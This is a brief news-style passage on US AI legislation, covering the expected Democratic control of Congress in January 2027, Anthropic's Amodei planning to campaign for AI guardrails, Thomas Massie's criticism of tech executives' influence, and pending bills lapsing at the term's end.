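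Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, which could make Cantwell chair of the Commerce Committee. Amodei expects an "intense time for AI legislation" and plans to campaign for strong guardrails. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. The bills now before Congress will lapse when its term ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
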